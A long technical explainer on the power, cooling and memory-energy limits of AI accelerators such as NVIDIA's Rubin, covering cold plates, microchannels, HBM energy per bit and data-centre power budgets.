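The two Rubin ratings probably belong to the same chip. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes them as two default settings that the user can choose in software. The higher setting raises total rack power by 20% but raises performance by much less.

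*Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) projected that a Rubin Ultra rack would draw 600 kilowatts. The rack was to hold 144 packages, so each would have accounted for about 4.2 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment. At the time, each package was to contain four computing dies of 800 square millimetres (heise online, *Kyber Rack*, 2026). *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has since cut the number of dies to two, so the earlier power projection no longer fits the package.

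From the H100 to Rubin at full power, TDP more than tripled, but average heat flux rose by only about two thirds. NVIDIA spread much of the added heat over a larger area by putting two large dies in each package. Average heat flux hardly changed until Rubin.

Rubin is harder to cool. The cold plate on the i7 could handle 168 W/cm² with the chip 80°C hotter than the incoming water. With 45°C coolant and a 100°C chip limit, the difference can be at most 55°C, and the same arrangement could handle only about 115 W/cm². That would be just enough for Rubin's efficient setting but well short of what it needs at full power. The packages differ too much for an exact comparison, but the estimate suggests why NVIDIA had to improve the layers above the die.

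### Finer channels and fewer layers

Narrower channels remove heat better, for reasons Tuckerman and Pease (1981) worked out in *High-Performance Heat Sinking for VLSI*. In a narrow channel the liquid flows in smooth layers, so heat has to diffuse from the wall into the stream. Halving the channel's width halves that distance and doubles the heat each square centimetre of wall can transfer per degree of temperature difference between the wall and the liquid. Narrower channels also fit more wall area into the same space, but pushing a viscous liquid through them takes more pressure.

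Chu and colleagues report that Rubin's cold plate has channels 100 micrometres apart, down from 150. NVIDIA also replaced the TIM2 with liquid metal. Liquid metal conducts heat well but corrodes copper, so both surfaces that touch it need a layer of gold.

A microchannel lid has coolant channels built into the lid, which removes the need for a separate cold plate and the TIM2 beneath it. All About Industries reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's chips, is testing silicon lids of this kind, bonded to the chip. *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra cooling* (Lee, 2026) compares 0.1-millimetre microchannels with vapour chambers. A vapour chamber is a flat, sealed box in which liquid evaporates over the hot spots and condenses elsewhere, spreading the heat.

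Another option is to leave out the lid and press the cold plate against the bare die, with a single interface layer between them. Tom's Hardware reports that large data-centre operators are considering this. However, the lid stiffens the package, and a bare die cracks more easily under uneven pressure.

The most specific claims about better cold plates come from Frore Systems, which makes them. Frore projects that its product would lower Rubin's temperature by up to 12°C, and that a 10°C reduction would raise output by around 15%. Both figures come from a thermal model, not measurements on a Rubin chip. A 10°C drop halves leakage. Even if speed rose in proportion to the power available, leakage would have to be about 23% of the chip's total power for halving it to raise output by 15%. That share is close to the runaway threshold in the earlier example, so the projection looks optimistic.

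### Channels in the silicon

Etching the channels into the back of the die removes the lid and both interface layers. Tuckerman and Pease built such a cooler in 1981 and removed 790 W/cm², more than five times Rubin's average heat flux, with a temperature rise of 71°C. *Jet-Enhanced Manifold Microchannels*, a more recent paper cited in *From Grid to Chip* (2026), reports reaching 3,000 W/cm² by combining channels with coolant jets. Such experiments generally use a heater instead of a working processor, which avoids the problem of uneven heat.

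Tests on working chips have shown smaller gains. A 2022 paper from Georgia Tech and Microsoft, summarised by Semiconductor Engineering, reported up to 44.4% less thermal resistance than a cold plate, with 0.3 times the coolant flow per watt. Van Erp and colleagues later found that the hottest core got very hot with this pin design.

Van Erp and colleagues tried to fix that by designing the channels to suit the chip. Their software divided the cooling layer into small cells and adjusted which were silicon and which were liquid until the hottest point was as cool as possible. The resulting channels look like a network of blood vessels, with narrow ones over the cores and wide ones leading to and from them. They etched this design 0.23 millimetres deep into an i7 die 0.42 millimetres thick, sealed a water supply on top and repeated the earlier test.

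The chip reached 5.3 gigahertz and 350 watts without throttling, and the experimenters stopped there because the voltage had reached its safe maximum. That is 2.2 times the 160 watts possible with air cooling and 1.4 times the power possible with a cold plate. (The paper reports a 219% increase over air, but 350 watts is 219% of 160 watts, so the increase is 119%.) On the i9, where they cut the channels into the die with a laser, the total thermal resistance was 0.16°C per watt, slightly less than that of the lid and interface layers alone in the ordinary package.

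Microsoft announced its own tests in September 2025. Bolgar's *AI chips are getting hotter*, on the company's website, reports that etched channels removed heat up to three times better than cold plates and cut the maximum temperature rise inside a GPU by 65%. These figures probably describe the same result, since a 65% smaller rise means the chip could produce 2.9 times as much heat for the same rise. Microsoft's *Microfluidic cooling* (2025) gives a capacity of more than 1,000 W/cm². heise online's *Liquid cooling for CPUs* criticizes the announcement for giving only relative improvements, which makes the GPU result hard to check.

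None of the recent tests on working chips is independent. Microsoft employees co-wrote both papers, and van Erp co-founded Corintis, the company that designed the channels with Microsoft. The i7 and i9 measurements are more credible than the announcement because the paper describes the equipment, load and temperatures in detail. But they were made on desktop processors, which are much smaller than accelerators.

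The bigger uncertainty is whether the channels will last. They are about as wide as a human hair, so particles can clog them, and cutting them deeper weakens the silicon. Van Erp and colleagues list clogging, erosion and leaks over years of use as open questions. A crack in an etched die will ruin the accelerator, while a server may survive a leak in a cold plate.

### Boiling the coolant

In two-phase cooling, liquid boils near the chip, and the vapour condenses elsewhere and flows back. Boiling a liquid absorbs far more heat than warming it. Boiling away a kilogram of water, for example, takes about 54 times as much heat as warming it by 10°C. The water's temperature stays constant as it boils, so the outlet side of the chip need not be hotter than the inlet side. Systems that immerse whole servers use fluids that do not conduct electricity, which absorb much less heat than water.

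An earlier study cited by van Erp and colleagues measured a thermal resistance of 0.25°C per watt for two-phase immersion cooling of the i9. This allowed the chip to give off 280 watts of heat for a temperature rise of 70°C, compared with 190 watts with a cold plate and 150 with air. However, van Erp and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the metal interface layer used in the immersion test. Their own etched channels removed more than 420 watts using ordinary liquid water.

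Boiling also becomes dangerous above a certain heat flux, when vapour covers the heated surface faster than liquid can return to it and the chip suddenly loses most of its cooling. In narrow channels, bubbles can push liquid backwards and disturb the flow to neighbouring chips on the same supply. Operators avoid these problems by boiling only a small part of the liquid, but this gives up much of the advantage of boiling.

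### What heat has cost so far

Chip-level heat has made AI accelerators more expensive, but it has not stopped them from getting faster. Rubin uses more than three times the power of the H100, and NVIDIA says it runs at full performance with 45°C coolant, a claim the company repeated at the Hot Chips conference (ServeTheHome, *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). Independent temperature measurements would be more convincing, but NVIDIA would find it hard to hide routine overheating from customers who buy thousands of chips.

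NVIDIA's Rubin needs liquid metal, gold plating, a metal stiffener and cold plates on every module, including the networking and power parts that fans used to cool. Liquid provides all of the cooling in Rubin's trays, up from 85% in Blackwell's. Chu and colleagues note that NVIDIA offered a less dense version of its Blackwell rack to customers whose buildings could not handle the heat, but offers no such version of the Rubin rack.

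Rubin Ultra comes closest to a case of heat blocking a design. According to Wccftech, NVIDIA may have returned to two dies because of the risk that thermal and structural stress would warp the large four-die package. Shilov attributes the change more broadly to manufacturing concerns. But NVIDIA reportedly plans to place two of the smaller packages side by side, which would keep the same amount of computing on each board. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) attributes the rack's delay mainly to a circuit board that connects the accelerators, and less to heat. NVIDIA replied that its roadmap was intact.

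Cold plates may still reach their limits. A Microsoft manager told Bolgar that anyone relying heavily on traditional ones could be "stuck" in as little as five years, or around 2030. Microsoft was promoting etched channels as an alternative at the time, and Rubin's finer channels and liquid metal have since extended what a cold plate can do. If the forecast proves right, manufacturers will have to choose between etched channels, whose reliability is unproven, and spreading the same computing over more silicon.

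## The energy cost of memory

Spreading the same computation over more silicon uses more energy because data has to travel further. When an accelerator runs a model for a single user, moving the model's weights to the arithmetic circuits takes far more energy than the arithmetic itself.

### What a millimetre costs

A wire's capacitance is proportional to its length, so sending a bit twice as far takes twice the energy. *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (2023), by NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, gives a figure of about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Adding two numbers takes about 1 femtojoule per bit, so an addition uses as much energy as moving the result 10 micrometres. A 48-millimetre round trip across a large GPU takes 4.8 picojoules per bit, or 77 picojoules for a 16-bit number. That is about 110 times the energy of one 16-bit operation on the H100.

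Shrinking did little to reduce the energy used by long wires, because a wire's capacitance per millimetre depends on the ratio between its thickness and its distance from its neighbours, and both shrink together. Wires inside a small circuit get shorter as the circuit shrinks, but wires that cross the whole chip stay the same length because designers fill the freed area with more circuits. Thinner wires also have more resistance, so designers place amplifiers along the long ones to keep signals fast, and these amplifiers use energy too.

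### From registers to HBM

Accelerators save energy by keeping data close to where they use it. Registers sit beside the arithmetic circuits and hold the numbers currently in use. Each GPU core has a few hundred kilobytes of shared memory, and all the cores share a larger L2 cache, which keeps copies of recently used data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the H100's L2 cache at 50 megabytes. The H100's main memory, HBM, holds 80 gigabytes but is much slower and further from the cores.

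The on-chip memories are SRAM, which usually needs six transistors per bit. HBM is DRAM, which stores each bit as charge on one capacitor, accessed through one transistor. Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024) estimate in *The Memory Wall* that SRAM costs more than 100 times as much per byte as DRAM. A model with 70 gigabytes of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would fill the L2 caches of 1,400 H100s, so in practice the weights stay in HBM.

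Mark Horowitz, a Stanford engineer, made this problem widely known in the 2010s with a table of energy use in 45-nanometre chips. John Hennessy reproduced it in Stanford slides from January 2026. The table lists 1.1 picojoules for a 16-bit multiplication, 10 for reading a small cache, 100 for reading a large one, and 1,300 to 2,600 for reading off-chip DRAM.

Each memory access in the table delivers 64 bits, enough for four 16-bit numbers, so fetching one number takes 300 to 600 times as much energy as an arithmetic operation. People often quote the last figure as proof that the ratio is a thousand, without dividing by four. The table also describes ordinary memory modules, which are centimetres from the processor across a circuit board. An HBM stack, made of 8 to 16 DRAM dies joined by vertical wires, is millimetres from the processor on a shared piece of silicon.

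Recent figures for HBM still range from about 3.4 to 13 picojoules per bit. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for an inference chip, cites 3.44 for HBM3E, the generation in many current accelerators. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a read-heavy test program on three H200s, GPUs similar to the H100 but with faster memory. The memory drew 248 watts on average while delivering 4.52 terabytes a second, or 6.9 picojoules per bit. This measurement includes the memory's idle power, which the 3.44 figure may leave out.

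The highest figure, 13.1 picojoules per bit, covers more of the data's path. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the A100, NVIDIA's accelerator from 2020, based on other researchers' measurements. Only 4.6 picojoules per bit comes from the memory and its link, and the remaining 8.5 is overhead inside the GPU.

| Memory | Energy per bit (pJ) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory, A100 | 1.6 | measured |
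| L2 cache, A100 | 4.7 | measured |
| HBM, A100, memory and link only | 4.6 | measured |
| HBM, A100, including the GPU's overhead | 13.1 | measured |
| HBM3E | 3.4 | reported |
| HBM3E, H200 under heavy reading | 6.9 | calculated from measured power |
| HBM4 | 6.2–6.7 | modelled |
| Ordinary DRAM, 2010s | 20–40 | Horowitz's table |

Even within HBM, moving data uses most of the energy. *RPU* models a read as 0.18 picojoules per bit for opening a row of cells, 0.15 for each layer the bit crosses vertically, and 0.2 for each millimetre it travels sideways. Ralph Wittig of AMD says in slides for a January 2026 Stanford meeting that as much as 90% of HBM power can go to moving data, most of it horizontally. Olgun and colleagues found some direct evidence of this in 36 chips of an older generation, HBM2. Reading from two of the four groups of cells in a channel drew 8.1% more current than reading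 from the other two, probably because the first two have longer wires.

HBM4, the newest generation, moves more data but saves little or no energy per bit. In the model by Olgun and colleagues, HBM4 at full speed uses between 94% and 100% as much energy per bit as HBM3E, depending on HBM4's voltages. Memory power therefore grows almost in proportion to bandwidth. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers uses limits like this to argue that hardware progress is running out.

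Rubin's power budget leaves little room for reading memory. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) calculate in *AMMA* that Rubin can do 795 8-bit operations for every byte it reads, which implies a bandwidth of about 22 terabytes a second. Reading at that rate would take about 620 watts at 3.5 picojoules per bit and 1,180 watts at 6.7. Yu and colleagues also attribute 73% of Rubin's design power to its two computing dies. That leaves 490 to 620 watts for everything else, depending on which power rating applies, so Rubin's budget seems to assume the lower energy figure.

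### One token for one user

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, a dense model uses every one of its weights. If it has 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, the accelerator has to read

70 × 10⁹ weights × 8 bits = 5.6 × 10¹¹ bits

At Dally's figure of 5 picojoules per bit for a DRAM access, that takes 2.8 joules. Each weight then needs one multiplication and one addition. At the H100's 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation, the arithmetic takes

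140 × 10⁹ operations × 0.7 pJ ≈ 0.1 joules

Reading the weights therefore takes about 28 times as much energy as using them. The ratio would be about 20 with the lowest HBM figures and over 70 with the A100's full 13.1 picojoules. The 0.1 joules for computation is, if anything, too high, since 8-bit operations take about half the energy of 16-bit ones.

The difference in time is even larger. The H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second, so the weights take 21 milliseconds to arrive. At peak speed, the arithmetic would take 0.07 milliseconds.

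In practice, accelerators also do unnecessary arithmetic. Their matrix circuits work on blocks of a fixed size, and when there are too few users to fill a block, the chip pads it with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100 serving between 1 and 32 users performed up to 64 times as many matrix operations as necessary. Multiplying by zero takes less energy than multiplying other numbers, but the padding and the data traffic it caused still accounted for up to about a fifth of the energy the chip used beyond its static power.

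### What users can share

Reading weights takes much less energy per user when many people use the same model at once, because the accelerator reads each weight once and applies it to everyone's next token. With 100 users, the 2.8 joules comes to 0.028 joules each, less than a third of the energy of the arithmetic. The two energies are equal at 28 users. Keeping the arithmetic circuits busy takes many more users. With 8-bit weights, each user adds two operations per byte, so Rubin would need about 400 users to reach its 795 operations per byte.

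For each earlier token in a conversation, the model has computed lists of numbers, called keys and values, that it needs again for every later token. The accelerator stores them in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Each user has a different conversation, so the accelerator has to read each cache separately, and adding users does not reduce the energy these reads take per token.

For Llama-3.1-70B, an open model the same size as the one in the example, *The 1/W Law* (2026) assumes about 55 kilobytes of cache per token on each of eight GPUs, or 440 kilobytes in total. After 10,000 tokens, a user's cache holds 4.4 gigabytes, and reading it takes about 0.18 joules at 5 picojoules per bit. After 100,000 tokens, reading the cache takes about 1.8 joules.

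| Users | Tokens of context each | Reading weights (J per token) | Reading context (J per token) | Arithmetic on weights (J per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2.8 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.03 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

Long conversations can therefore use up most of the energy that sharing saved. The caches in the last row would also need 4.4 terabytes of space, more than the combined memory of 50 H100s. Model designers have reduced the problem by having several parts of a model use the same keys and values. Yu and colleagues calculate that with this method, Qwen3 does 32 operations for each byte of cache it reads, only 4% of what Rubin could do in the time it takes to read that byte.

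The memory that uses the least energy per bit may not use the least energy per token, because users served at the same time can share memory reads. Karfakis and colleagues modelled a large Qwen3 model on up to 16 A100-like GPUs and compared HBM with GDDR7, a type of memory that sits on the circuit board. GDDR7 uses 1.4 times as much energy per bit, but each GPU could have 128 gigabytes of it instead of 40 gigabytes of HBM. When every user received more than 20 tokens a second, HBM produced 12 to 15% more tokens per joule. At lower speeds, the GPUs could use the larger memory to serve more users at once, and GDDR7 produced up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule as HBM.

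### Memory's share of the power

In the H200 test by Olgun and colleagues, HBM drew 248 watts, about 35% of the GPU's 700-watt limit. The test program was designed to read as fast as possible, so this is a rough ceiling for HBM's share of an accelerator's power.

Yu and colleagues ran the attention step of Qwen3 model inference, which reads the KV cache, on an H100 with a single user and a long context. The arithmetic circuits ran at about 5% of their capacity, yet the GPU drew 693 watts, almost its full rating. According to their breakdown, HBM used less than 200 watts and static power accounted for 125. Most of the remaining 370 watts went to moving data inside the chip and to control circuits. The last-level cache alone used 130 watts but was of little use. In a related test with 16 users, it held the required data about 13% of the time, and less than 1% for longer contexts.

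In that study, Yu and colleagues measured only the total directly and relied partly on modelling for the breakdown. They also propose a rival chip without such a cache, which gives them a reason to make the GPU look wasteful. But the A100 figures agree with them, because about two thirds of the 13.1 picojoules is overhead inside the GPU. HBM therefore accounts for only part of the energy that memory uses.

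The energy per token also depends on how a chip's power rises with the number of users. *The 1/W Law* uses a curve fitted to H100 measurements, in which power is halfway between its idle and full levels at about 18 simultaneous requests. Power rises more slowly than the number of tokens, so a busier chip uses less energy per token. In the test by Yu and colleagues, a single user drove the H100 to nearly full power because a very long context keeps more of the cores busy.

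Training reads less data from HBM per calculation because it processes thousands of tokens together and reuses each weight for all of them. For example, with the energies that Karfakis and colleagues use for the A100, the arithmetic to multiply two 8,192 by 8,192 grids of 16-bit numbers takes 0.77 joules, while moving the two grids and their product to or from HBM once takes only 0.04 joules. But the cores cannot hold whole grids, so they fetch the same pieces from the L2 cache repeatedly. If they work on blocks of 128 by 256 results, those fetches take about 0.5 joules, so most of the data-movement energy is used on the chip.

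Karfakis and colleagues tested their model on 70 training runs using one to eight A100s. Its energy predictions were off by 3 to 4.4% on average, so it is a reasonable guide to the energy used in training on that GPU. During inference, reading a user's prompt relies less on HBM than writing the answer does. Long, Hao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Upright DRAM on Logic* that the processor handles the prompt's tokens together and reuses each weight for all of them, so its speed is limited by arithmetic, whereas memory bandwidth is the limit when it writes the answer.

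### Memory on top of the processor

Because moving data over a distance takes so much energy, the obvious remedy is to put the memory directly above or below the processor. Bits then travel micrometres instead of millimetres, and they can cross anywhere on the chip's surface instead of only at its edges. Wittig's slides give about 12 picojoules per bit for memory on the circuit board, 3.5 for HBM and 0.2 for memory bonded onto the processor. Another option is to do some of the computing inside the memory.

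The American inference-chip company d-Matrix has demonstrated this saving with a test chip that bonds a processor die face to face with a DRAM die, with connections 36 micrometres apart. Sudeep Bhoja, the company's chief technology officer, reported 0.35 picojoules per bit at the same Stanford meeting. At that rate, reading the weights in the 70-billion-parameter example would take 0.2 joules per token instead of 2.8.

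That comparison is probably too favourable. HotHardware gives a similar figure, 0.37, for a newer d-Matrix chip called Raptor, and describes it as the energy of input and output. If that description is right, the figure leaves out the energy needed to open rows of memory cells and to move the data onwards inside the processor. d-Matrix's own article, *Going Vertical*, compares 0.3 to 0.4 picojoules with 3 to 4 for HBM, but the HBM figure may include more of these steps. Capacity is also a problem. According to ServeTheHome, each Raptor card has 32 gigabytes of stacked memory, so the example model would need three cards for its weights alone.

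Heat is the other difficulty. Either the processor's heat has to pass through the memory, or its power and signals do. Researchers at Stanford estimate that the thermal resistance of a stack of chips can be eight times that of an advanced heat sink. In that case, improving the heat sink makes little difference, because most of the temperature rise happens inside the stack.

A freshly written DRAM cell holds only about 40,000 electrons, according to Patel and colleagues, and they gradually leak away. The memory therefore has to refresh every cell, reading and rewriting it as often as every 32 milliseconds. Cells leak faster when they are hot, so above 85°C the memory refreshes them twice as often.

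Refreshing probably takes up a larger share of a busy HBM stack's time than of its energy. Long and colleagues calculate that it blocks a memory channel for 9% of the time below 85°C and would block it for about 18% of the time above that temperature. The HBM2 chips that Olgun and colleagues tested drew less than a third as much current when refreshing constantly as when reading constantly. Refreshing for 9% of the time would add only 1 or 2% to the power of a chip that is reading at full speed. Patel and colleagues put refreshing at 10% or more of DRAM power, but that share is plausible only for memory that does less reading.

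In December 2025, imec presented simulations of HBM stacked on a GPU. The design had four HBM stacks, each with twelve DRAM dies, between the GPU and the cooling (Silicon Semiconductor, *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures*, 2025). Under a realistic training load, the simulated GPU reached 141.7°C, compared with 69.1°C when the memory was beside the GPU and the cooling was the same.

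The imec researchers then merged HBM stacks, improved the silicon that conducts the heat, cooled the package from both sides and halved the GPU's clock frequency. Together these changes brought the peak temperature down to 70.8°C, cool enough for normal refreshing. Halving the clock lowered the temperature from 120°C to below 100°C, but it also reduced training speed by 28%. The speed fell by less than half, presumably because part of each training step does not depend on the GPU's clock.

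According to imec, the slower package is still better than the conventional one because it does more computing in the same area. That helps buyers who are short of space, but not those who want the most speed from each GPU. The simulations do not show whether the package does more computing per joule.

Karfakis and colleagues modelled stacked memory under a fixed power limit. They limited an A100-sized chip to 250 watts instead of 400, to keep its heat per area similar to that of an ordinary A100 package. Stacking the memory still made text generation 85% faster. Training became only 17% faster, and with a 200-watt limit it was 7% slower than on the ordinary A100. Stacking therefore looks much more useful for inference than for training, unless the processor also becomes more efficient.

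Long and colleagues found a stricter heat limit. In their simulations, a processor giving off 120 W/cm², slightly more than Rubin's average at its efficient setting, reached 105°C with HBM on top. The heat limited the memory's bandwidth to 3.1 terabytes a second, compared with 14.9 for HBM beside the processor. They propose standing the DRAM dies on edge, like books on a shelf, with coolant flowing between them. The processor's heat could escape upwards through the gaps, and bandwidth could reach 45 terabytes a second.

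That figure assumes much finer connections than anyone has demonstrated for upright memory. All of a die's power and data have to pass through its bottom edge. With today's connections, the design would deliver only 2.6 terabytes a second, less than a third of what current HBM could deliver if placed beside the same processor.

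## Power and cooling in large server clusters

Every watt an accelerator uses has to come from the site's power supply and leave the site as heat. The largest AI sites now have more than a gigawatt of computing equipment, so each needs more electricity than the city of San Diego, which draws about 800 megawatts on average.

### From the grid to the chip

A wire with resistance R that carries a current I turns I²R watts into heat. At ten times the voltage, a tenth of the current delivers the same power, so the loss falls a hundredfold. Large sites therefore take their power at very high voltage. On 29 November 2026, Elon Musk wrote that his Colossus 2 cluster in Memphis was getting a 500,000-volt connection, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026).

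A chip runs at around 1 volt, so the voltage has to come down in stages. Transformers at the site's substation lower it to tens of thousands of volts, and transformers beside each building lower it to a few hundred. A battery system after these transformers supplies power during any short interruption. Power supplies in the rack convert the alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts, and regulators next to the chip lower that to around 1 volt.

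Some electricity is lost at each stage on the way to the chip. With typical efficiencies of 99% for each of the two sets of transformers, 96% for the battery system, 97% for the rack supplies and 90% for the regulators, about 82% of the electricity reaches the chip. The last stages are the hardest to improve because the currents are so large. A 227-kilowatt Rubin rack needs about 4,200 amperes at 54 volts. NVIDIA plans to feed later racks at 800 volts, which would cut the current for the same power to about 280 amperes.

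Other equipment takes a larger share than these losses. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives figures from a company filing for the first part of that cluster, which started up in October 2025 with about 110,000 Blackwell accelerators and 210 megawatts of server power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14% to server power for other computing equipment, such as the network between racks, then multiplies the total by 1.4 to include cooling and the rest of the building. With a TDP of 1,200 watts per accelerator, the power divides roughly as follows.

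| Use | Megawatts at peak | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, at their TDP | 132 | 39% |
| Rest of the servers | 78 | 23% |
| Network between racks and other computing equipment | 29 | 9% |
| Cooling, and conversion before the servers | 96 | 29% |
| Whole site | 335 | 100% |

A Blackwell accelerator rated at 1.2 kilowatts thus needs about 3 kilowatts from the site's supply.

### What PUE counts

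Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment (IT power), so it cannot be lower than 1. At a PUE of 1.4, every watt of IT power needs another 0.4 watts for cooling, power conversion and lighting.

Most published figures for power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, are annual averages. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, while the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average of 1.44 for sites of 30 megawatts or more, most of which still cool their servers mainly with air. Older sites were less efficient. Parker writes that cooling has historically used up to 40% of a data centre's electricity, and a site at that level would have a PUE of at least 1.67.

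The yearly average PUE works for estimating an electricity bill, but the power supply has to be big enough for the hottest afternoon. Epoch AI therefore estimates a peak PUE for each site, by default 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

PUE can also be misleading because fans inside a server count as computing equipment. Suppose a site's IT equipment uses 100 megawatts, including 10 for server fans, and cooling and power conversion use another 30. Its PUE is 1.30. If the operator switches to liquid cooling and removes the fans, and nothing else changes, the site uses 120 megawatts instead of 130, but its PUE rises to 1.33. A comparison of air and liquid cooling should use total power for the same amount of computing.

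Cooling chips with liquid does not guarantee a low PUE. OpenAI's planned Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use closed-loop liquid cooling and have 1.4 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimates that the whole campus will need about 2 gigawatts, a peak PUE of about 1.4. The liquid only carries heat to the outside of the building, and most of the cooling energy depends on how the heat is released there.

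### Chillers, towers and dry coolers

A chiller is a large refrigerator. It is necessary when the coolant has to be colder than the outdoor air, because heat does not flow from cold to hot unless a compressor does work. The least work per joule of heat is

(T_hot − T_cold) ÷ T_cold

with both temperatures in kelvin. Suppose the operator wants water at 20°C on a 35°C day. The refrigerant has to be colder than the water, at perhaps 15°C (288 K), and then hotter than the outdoor air, at perhaps 50°C. The minimum is 35 ÷ 288, or 12% of the heat removed. Real chillers need about twice that, so a megawatt of heat costs about 240 kilowatts of electricity. On a 10°C night, the same chiller would need only about 70.

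Warmer water narrows the temperature gap, so each extra degree in this example saves about 3% of the compressor's energy, close to the industry estimate of 4% that Parker quotes.

An evaporative cooling tower lets some of its water evaporate, which cools the rest below the temperature of the air. At 35°C and 40% humidity, it can cool the water to about 24°C at best. In practice, it might deliver water at 28°C for little more than the cost of fans and pumps. The towers are also compact. Epoch AI examined seven at Google's site in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated that together they can remove 210 megawatts of heat, almost exactly the value in the site's permit.

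A dry cooler is a big radiator with fans. It uses no water and no compressor, but it can't cool the liquid below the air temperature, and it needs a gap of perhaps 10°C between the two to work at a reasonable size. Its fans use little power. Removing a megawatt of heat with air that warms by 10°C takes about 83 cubic metres of air a second. Pushing that air through the radiator at a typical pressure drop takes around 17 kilowatts, or less than 2% of the heat removed.

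Supplying coolant at 45°C rather than 20°C greatly reduces the need for chillers. If the coolant leaves a dry cooler 10°C warmer than the outdoor air, the cooler can supply 45°C coolant whenever the air is below about 35°C, but 20°C coolant only when the air is below 10°C. Much of the world is nearly always below 35°C. NVIDIA's head of data-centre cooling told Parker that its design might need chillers in some climates for about 1% of the year, or 88 hours. With fans and pumps at 3 to 4% and conversion losses at 5%, such a site could run at a PUE of about 1.1.

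The saving at the peak is smaller because operators in Texas and Arizona, where afternoons can exceed 35°C, still have to buy chillers and reserve power for them, or slow the accelerators down for a few hours. The chillers do less work, however, and keeping coolant at 45°C on a 40°C day would take power equal to roughly 10% of the heat removed.

Hotter coolant also increases the power a chip loses to leakage. If leakage doubles for every 10°C, a chip that loses 2% of its power to leakage with coolant at 20°C would lose about 11% at 45°C. That increase would offset more than a third of the chiller power saved on a hot day, and more than all of it on a cold night. Leakage in real chips may depend less on temperature than this rule suggests, but an operator in a cool climate may do best to let the coolant get as cold as the weather allows.

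### Water or electricity

Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 million joules, so a site that removed a steady megawatt of heat this way would evaporate 13 million litres a year. Parker puts the use of conventional cooling towers at 2.6 million gallons, or about 10 million litres, per megawatt per year. Parker's lower figure is reasonable because Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres draw only 60 to 80% of their capacity on average. At that rate, a gigawatt site would use about 27 million litres a day.

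At least six of the seven Stargate sites use closed loops, in which the same liquid circulates for years, instead of evaporative cooling. Epoch AI attributes the choice to public concern about water and notes that closed loops are less energy-efficient than evaporation. At the Shackelford County campus, evaporative cooling with a peak PUE of 1.2 would cut power needs from 2 gigawatts to about 1.7. With the same 2 gigawatts, the campus could instead run 19% more computing equipment.

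When electricity is the limit, evaporating water for cooling can leave more power for computing. The tradeoff between water and electricity is less clear over a whole year, because a closed loop needs extra power mainly in hot weather and many power stations also evaporate water. Hotter coolant eases this tradeoff by reducing the electricity that a dry site needs, and NVIDIA advertises its 45°C design as using no water.

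### A one-gigawatt site

Take a site with a supply of 1 gigawatt, a peak PUE of 1.2 and racks of Rubin accelerators at full power. Such a rack draws up to 3.15 kilowatts per accelerator. With the same 14% for networking and other computing equipment as before:

1,000 MW ÷ 1.2 = 833 MW of IT power

833 MW ÷ 1.14 = 731 MW for the racks

731 MW ÷ 3.15 kW ≈ 232,000 accelerators

At a PUE of 1.4, the site could run only 199,000.

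Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers. At that precision, Rubin's peak speed is about 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. No training run reaches the peak, because the chips also have to wait for data and for one another. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Meta reported about 40% for its Llama 3 model in 2024, at 16 bits, and 30% is a reasonable assumption for 8-bit training. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so it performs

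232,000 × 17.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.05 × 10²⁸ FLOP

That is roughly 500 times the usual estimate of training compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. The same run would perform 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations at 16 bits, or 2.1 × 10²⁸ at 4 bits if utilisation stayed at 30%.

The run would use up to 2.4 terawatt-hours. At that level, it would perform 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, about a sixth of what the datasheet figures imply for 8-bit arithmetic at 2,300 watts. The figure is lower because only a little over half the site's power reaches the accelerators, and they run at less than a third of their peak speed. Actual efficiency should be somewhat higher, since chips that spend much of their time waiting draw less than their maximum power.

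### More chips on the same supply

NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 Rubin accelerators per 100 megawatts would mean 400,000 on this site, far more than 232,000. At their maximum, the racks for 40,000 accelerators would draw 126 megawatts before cooling. With a PUE of 1.1 and the same networking allowance, 100 megawatts would leave the racks about 2 kilowatts per accelerator, less than two thirds of the maximum.

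Operators have traditionally reserved enough power for every rack to reach its peak at once. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* explains that this leaves power unused in racks that seldom need their full share, while a busier rack may not have enough. NVIDIA uses the name DSX MaxLPS, for land, power and shell, for a method that includes shifting unused power between racks.

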